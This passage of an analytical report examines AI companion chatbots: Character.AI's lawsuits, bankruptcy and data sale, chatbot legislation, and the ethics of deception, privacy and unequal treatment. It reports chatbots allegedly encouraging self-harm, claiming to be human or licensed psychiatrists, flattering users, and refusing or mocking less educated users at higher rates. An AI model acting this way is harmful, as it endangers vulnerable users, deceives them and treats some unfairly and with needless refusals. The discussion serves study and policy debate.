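There is less evidence about children. JCOTS describes a study of 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by self-identified teenagers. Some had started using it for creative play or support and ended up losing sleep, falling behind at school and struggling to stop. People who are struggling have more reason to post, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often. In Common Sense's 2025 survey, around a third of teenagers who used AI companions said they had felt uncomfortable with something the chatbot said or did. Nearly 40%, probably including some of the same teenagers,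 said they had practised social skills with the chatbot and then used them in real life.

### The rise and bankruptcy of Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher), founded Character.AI in 2021. Users could create characters based on fictional or real people and publish them for others to talk to. By March 2023 investors valued the company at about $1 billion, and in 2024 Google licensed its technology and hired both founders.

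In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a romantic and sexual relationship and encouraged him to kill himself.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed claims that the app was a defective product. The companies settled this case and several related ones in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

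Other families made similar allegations. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, said she had told a character about her suicidal thoughts. Two Texas families sued in December 2024, and one alleged that a chatbot had brought up self-harm with their 17-year-old son and suggested that limits on his screen time were abusive enough to drive someone to murder.

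Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged users to cut, starve or kill themselves, and Pennsylvania alleges that they posed as doctors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). Pennsylvania's complaint concerns a character named Emilie that presented itself as a psychiatrist. The state doesn't need to show that Emilie made anyone ill, because pretending to hold a medical licence can be unlawful in itself.

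Character.AI restricted minors' use of its platform in stages. In December 2024 it gave them a separate model with stricter filters and began notifying users who had been on the platform for an hour. In October 2025 it announced that from 25 November it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, although they could still read their old chats and make videos.

That ban could help researchers learn how companion apps affect teenagers. People who had turned 18 in early November could keep chatting, while those born a few weeks later could not. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so the ban would probably explain a difference in their sleep, school marks or loneliness that winter. If some of the younger group lied about their age or moved to ChatGPT, the difference could be small, but it would still show what such a ban achieves in practice.

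Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), using a procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). But the company also told the court that its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Its failure is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits will drive unsafe companion apps off the market.

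The app itself will probably survive. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for it with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The two deals total about a twentieth of investors' 2023 valuation of the company. The court will hold a hearing on both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

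Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the winning bidder for the bankrupt company's assets was formed in November and that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, is behind it. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale, mainly over the privacy of users' chats. They say 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts belong to minors. The company says it won't transfer those accounts and that the buyer will maintain its safety standards. Buyers in such sales usually take the assets free of earlier claims, so families who have not settled may have to seek compensation from whatever remains of the old company.

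### How lawmakers have responded

State legislators in the United States introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Many of these laws have special rules for minors, partly because a presidential order discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but made an exception for child safety.

Several states copied California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for keeping them from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must not produce sexually explicit material, and the company must disclose that the chatbot is not human and suggest a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue.

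Congress has not passed a chatbot law. These were the main proposals as of August 2026:

| Bill | Main rules for chatbots | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Bars minors from AI companions and requires companies to verify users' ages | Introduced |
| CHATBOT Act | Bars advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence | Introduced |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Requires disclosure and break reminders for minors, and blocks state laws on the same matters | Introduced |
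| KIDS Act | Requires disclosure, and crisis resources and break reminders for minors | Passed the House |

Most of these rules address the dangers of mistaking a chatbot for a person or a doctor, talking to it during a crisis, sexual content for minors, and very long sessions. The crisis rules respond to a real problem, since companion apps in the Singapore test rarely referred suicidal users to help. But Grok detected the danger in 85% of its conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. A law that requires only detection and a hotline number would allow a chatbot to give the number and then keep agreeing with a user that life isn't worth living.

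The rules on disclosure and breaks will probably have less effect. People confide in chatbots even when they know they are talking to a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. The participants in Sahandi and Banks's study spent about five and a half hours a week with their companions, or 47 minutes a day, so a typical user among them would hardly ever see a reminder that appears after three hours.

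Some critics think the rules are too weak. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions at the industry's request, including ones for smart speakers and video games. Rules that protect only users a company knows to be minors may also discourage companies from finding out users' ages. JCOTS adds that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce these laws.

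Others object that strict rules would take useful tools away from young people. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but in the same month vetoed a bill that would have barred minors from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill was so broad that it might lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since no developer can guarantee what a language model will write. Age checks also burden adults, who may have to show identification before they can talk about something private. Some critics also argue that the First Amendment protects users' right to read what a chatbot writes.

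JCOTS prefers to regulate design. It suggests that every chatbot should start in a version that flatters less, doesn't imitate human feelings and doesn't engage in romance. A 13-year-old who wanted help with homework would then not be offered a romantic partner, but adults could turn these features on, and parents could adjust the settings for their children. The case for limiting flattery is fairly good, because in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial a flattering chatbot made people less satisfied with their real social lives. There is less evidence for removing warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, adults who used a warmer chatbot for a month were no worse off than those who used a colder one, and nobody has run a comparable trial with children.

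## Deception, privacy and unequal treatment

Users may have a complaint if a company lets its chatbot pass as human, sells their conversations or gives them worse answers when they write in dialect, even if no trial shows that they are worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether these complaints matter in themselves or only because of the effects that such conduct usually has.

### Wrongs that leave no damage

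The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who picks the lock of your home while you are out and naps in your bed. He doesn't damage the lock, wears clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off, yet almost everyone thinks he has wronged you. The same seems true of a man who reads his flatmate's diary and puts it back where it was.

Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, uses Scanlon's moral theory to show how an act can wrong someone without setting back their interests. People have strong interests in privacy and in controlling their homes, so they can reasonably reject a rule that would let strangers use their beds. They are therefore entitled to expect strangers to stay out, and an intruder who violates that expectation wrongs them even if the visit sets back none of their interests.

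Others think only effects count. Under classic utilitarianism, breaking a promise is wrong only because of its consequences for other people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tony Doyle argues in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) that covertly watching someone is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, though he would severely punish voyeurs whose spying comes to light and does grave harm. The American judge Richard Posner makes a similar argument in *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*. He thinks a woman suffers no practical harm if a stranger in a remote country sees secretly taken nude photographs of her and they are then destroyed, but that her distress is a harm if she finds out.

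Oddly, this view implies that if the man who read the diary comes to regret it, he has nothing to apologise for and should keep quiet, because a confession would cause his flatmate distress where there had been none. Most people would say he already owes his flatmate an apology, even if it would be kinder not to make one. Defenders of the view can reply that people feel this way because snoopers are usually caught, so it is useful to condemn them all.

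The disagreement matters less for chatbots than for diaries, because Doyle's conclusion covers only spying that stays secret. A company that stores millions of conversations can't guarantee that any spying on them will stay secret.

### Passing as human and claiming feelings

Fournier-Tombs and McHardy note that in medical ethics, respect for autonomy includes telling the truth, obtaining informed consent and keeping confidences. Deception undermines autonomy even when a conversation goes well. Someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person relies on a false belief when deciding how much to reveal and how far to trust the reply.

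Chatbots can now pass as human in short conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants message a person and a chatbot for five minutes, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it 73% of the time. Without the persona, they chose it 36% of the time.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people mistake a chatbot for a human in everyday life. It must be rare among people who open ChatGPT on purpose, but it is more likely when a business gives a model a human name and a job. Alex Diep (2025) told 16 freely downloadable models to play professionals such as a neurosurgeon, then asked where their expertise came from. Depending on the model, about 3% to 74% of the answers disclosed that it was an AI.

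In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive problems, fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot, and died of his injuries. The chatbot had assured him it was real and given him an address in New York, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters. Even if Wongbandue had come home safely, the chatbot would have deceived him.

In companion apps, at least, chatbots claim to have feelings more often than they claim to be human. A user who asks a character in a romance to declare its love knows that the answer is fiction and is not deceived. A chatbot can mislead a lonely man, however, if it tells him unprompted that it missed him. Nobody can prove that a language model feels nothing, but the company has no good evidence that its chatbot missed him, and the company profits if he believes it did.

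Trials may never detect harm from chatbots' claims to have feelings. Kirk and colleagues found that their warmer chatbots, which made such claims, left users no worse off than the colder ones did. But that doesn't settle whether it is acceptable for a company to tell people such things without reason to think them true.

### Experiments on people who don't know

Researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments over several months on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a separate model first guessed the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules already prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its members learned of the experiment only in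 April 2025, after it had ended.

The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it and that the risks were small. The risks may have been small, since the members had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments and nobody has shown that the comments injured anyone. But the members had not agreed to take part in research, or to have a machine try to persuade them with a made-up story about being raped. The researchers decided not to publish their results after the protests, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

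Covert academic experiments of this kind are probably rare, but companies routinely compare versions of a chatbot on users who don't know about the test. Before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI tried it on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Terms of service usually permit such tests, but few people who accept the terms know what they have agreed to.

Asking for consent to every test would be excessive. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. This objection is hard to justify, because if a company may give all its users a new version without asking, it does them no further wrong by first giving it to half of them and checking the results. This reasoning does not excuse the Zurich experiment, because posting the invented stories would have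 been wrong even without random assignment. A developer should also ask for users' consent before testing a version it suspects is bad for them.

### Conversations as training data and advertising

Companies commonly train models on their users' conversations. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to use people's chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely.

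People can often opt out, but not opting out is poor evidence of consent. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they frequently agree to privacy policies without reading them. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it asked existing users to choose, which was better than changing a policy that many people wouldn't read. But the switch allowing training was on by default, below a prominent button for accepting the new terms. Someone who pressed the button to get back to work legally agreed to the training, perhaps without meaning to.

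Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to choose which advertisements and posts they see. Meta says it excludes subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. People can opt out only by not using the assistant. A man who asks about hiking trails and then sees an advertisement for boots may be better off if he needed boots. He might still object that Meta used his question for advertising when he only wanted an answer. That objection would be weak if he knew about the arrangement and could easily have used another assistant, but much stronger if he had confided in the assistant before the policy changed.

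### Exposed conversations

Some users lose their privacy by accident. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. Users had pressed a "share" button to send a conversation to someone, which created a public web page without warning them. In early 2026 a security researcher told 404 Media that he could access about 300 million messages from 25 million users of an app called Chat & Ask AI, because its makers had set up a database incorrectly.

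The company may have wronged its users even if nobody except the researcher looked at those messages. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, argue that exposing someone to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk wrongs them even if no harm follows. American courts usually allow a negligence claim only if the risk leads to harm, which Adar and Perry consider unfair. If two companies are equally careless with people's confessions, users may be able to sue only the one that happens to attract a blackmailer. Even a careful company can be hacked, so their argument doesn't make every leak a wrong, but leaving a database open is hard to excuse.

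### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The dispute over Character.AI's bankruptcy sale is largely about whether a company may pass on what people told it in confidence. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) lists the 42 attorneys general who object, from 41 states and the District of Columbia. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports their main arguments. The chats include sexual conversations and talk of self-harm with "therapist" characters, and the buyer would receive them along with users' profiles, IP addresses and, for some users, a risk score that the company had assigned. Yet the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

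The states also said that the proposed deal did not bind the buyer to that policy. The buyer could ignore requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. Oregon's attorney general warned that the buyer could sell the chats again.

Character.AI replied on 2 December, after the auction, that the buyer is not a data broker. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it said users' information has to move with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chat histories. This is a fair point, since an adult who has talked to the same character for two years might be upset to lose it. The company's promise to leave out minors' accounts meets the most serious objection, but what adults have shared in private deserves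 protection too. The company could ask each user's permission before transferring their chats, or the court could require the buyer to keep Character.AI's earlier promises and honour deletion requests.

Removing the children's chats may not remove everything Character.AI took from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that the company trains its models on users' conversations and that models can retain personal information from their training data. He also describes a test by two consumer groups in which a "therapist" character promised to keep whatever the user shared between the two of them. Kentucky alleges that the company used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this.

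The states have asked the judge to exclude from the sale both the sensitive data and the models trained on it. As precedent, they cite a 2022 case in which the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, made the diet company WW destroy data it had collected from children under 13 and any algorithms built with that data. Destroying a model does little for a child whose chats were used to train it, unless the model would have revealed something about her. The remedy makes more sense as a way to keep the company from profiting from the chats, if using them was wrong, or to deter other companies.

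### Worse answers for some people

A chatbot can treat people unequally and still benefit all of them. Suppose an assistant answers medical questions correctly 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Yoruba, and a woman who speaks only Yoruba would otherwise find the right answer 40% of the time. The assistant has helped her, not harmed her, but she may still have a complaint of unfairness, since Fournier-Tombs and McHardy count a higher error rate for one group of patients as discrimination.

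Chatbots often perform better in some languages than in others. Weihao Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave models the same exam questions in up to 29 languages and found that scores differed by as much as 24 percentage points between widely used languages and those with less text to train on. Performance also varies by dialect. Fangru Lin and colleagues (2025) had speakers of African American English rewrite more than 1,200 reasoning problems in their dialect, and almost all the models tested did worse on the rewritten versions.

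Some models also give different answers depending on a user's apparent background or way of writing. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT added short biographies of invented users to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages by adding typing errors, stray spaces or anxious language. Models became 7 to 9% more likely to tell the patient to manage at home, although the medical facts were the same.

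A user's name makes much less difference. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared ChatGPT's answers to identical requests from users with different names. The quality was about the same, and the differences reflected a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases, rising to about 1% for older models on some tasks. In one example, ChatGPT took a request for "ECE" projects to mean early childhood education when the user had a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name, though a woman studying engineering could quickly correct the mistake.

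The effect also depends on the question. Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) found little difference between male and female personas when models answered exam questions, but a large one when they gave advice on salary negotiations. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model suggested that an experienced medical specialist in Denver ask for $400,000 if male and $280,000 if female.

All these researchers tested models that companies have since replaced, so their figures may not describe current assistants. They also chose what information about each user to give the models. A biography that includes someone's schooling probably reveals more than most people mention in one question, but an assistant that stores months of conversations may have at least as much information.

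Users can't meaningfully consent to a worse answer, because each sees only their own. Unequal treatment is therefore a problem of explainability as well as fairness. *Ethical Design of Conversational Agents* (Wambsganss, Höch and colleagues, 2021) applies principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that require enough disclosure for people to understand an AI system's results and challenge them. The woman in Denver could challenge her figure only if she knew what the same model would have told a man.

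Unequal treatment can be wrong even when it does no harm, depending partly on the reason for it. *Harmless Discrimination*, by Adam Slavny and Tom Parr, imagines a Cambridge admissions officer who rejects applicants because of their skin colour but secures each of them an extra place at Oxford. The applicants like both universities equally, so they lose nothing they care about, yet she seems to wrong them. Someone might reply that the rejection is itself a small harm, so Slavny and Parr add the example of a teacher who gives pupils undeserved detentions but spares ethnic minorities because she dislikes their company. Those she spares are better off, but her prejudice is still objectionable.

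These examples depend on prejudice, but a developer whose model does badly in Yoruba usually isn't prejudiced against Yoruba speakers. The philosopher Deborah Hellman's account of discrimination, which Slavny and Parr also discuss, fits some chatbot cases better. She argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as unworthy of equal concern, whatever anyone intended. A mocking reply to someone with little schooling could demean them in this way even if it contained no errors.

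Lower accuracy in some languages is a weaker complaint by itself. If developers withheld each language until the assistant answered as well in it as in English, Yoruba speakers would lose a useful tool and nobody would gain. The complaint is stronger when a developer knows about a gap it could cheaply close, or advertises the assistant as equally good in every language.

### Does it matter how often chatbots injure people?

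The more often chatbots injure people, the more developers should do to prevent it. If chatbots injured almost nobody, developers would have less reason to spend money on crisis detection or to accept safeguards that inconvenience other users.

The other principles don't depend on it in the same way. On Healey's view, the Reddit users had a claim to honest treatment regardless of how they felt afterwards. For people who think only effects matter, the principles do depend on effects, which include, besides injuries, distress when people discover a deception, the risk that a stranger will read their conversations, and the loss of trust in chatbots that would have helped them. Proof that chatbots rarely injure anyone would therefore weaken the case for some safeguards, but it wouldn't make consent, honesty, privacy and fairness irrelevant on either view.
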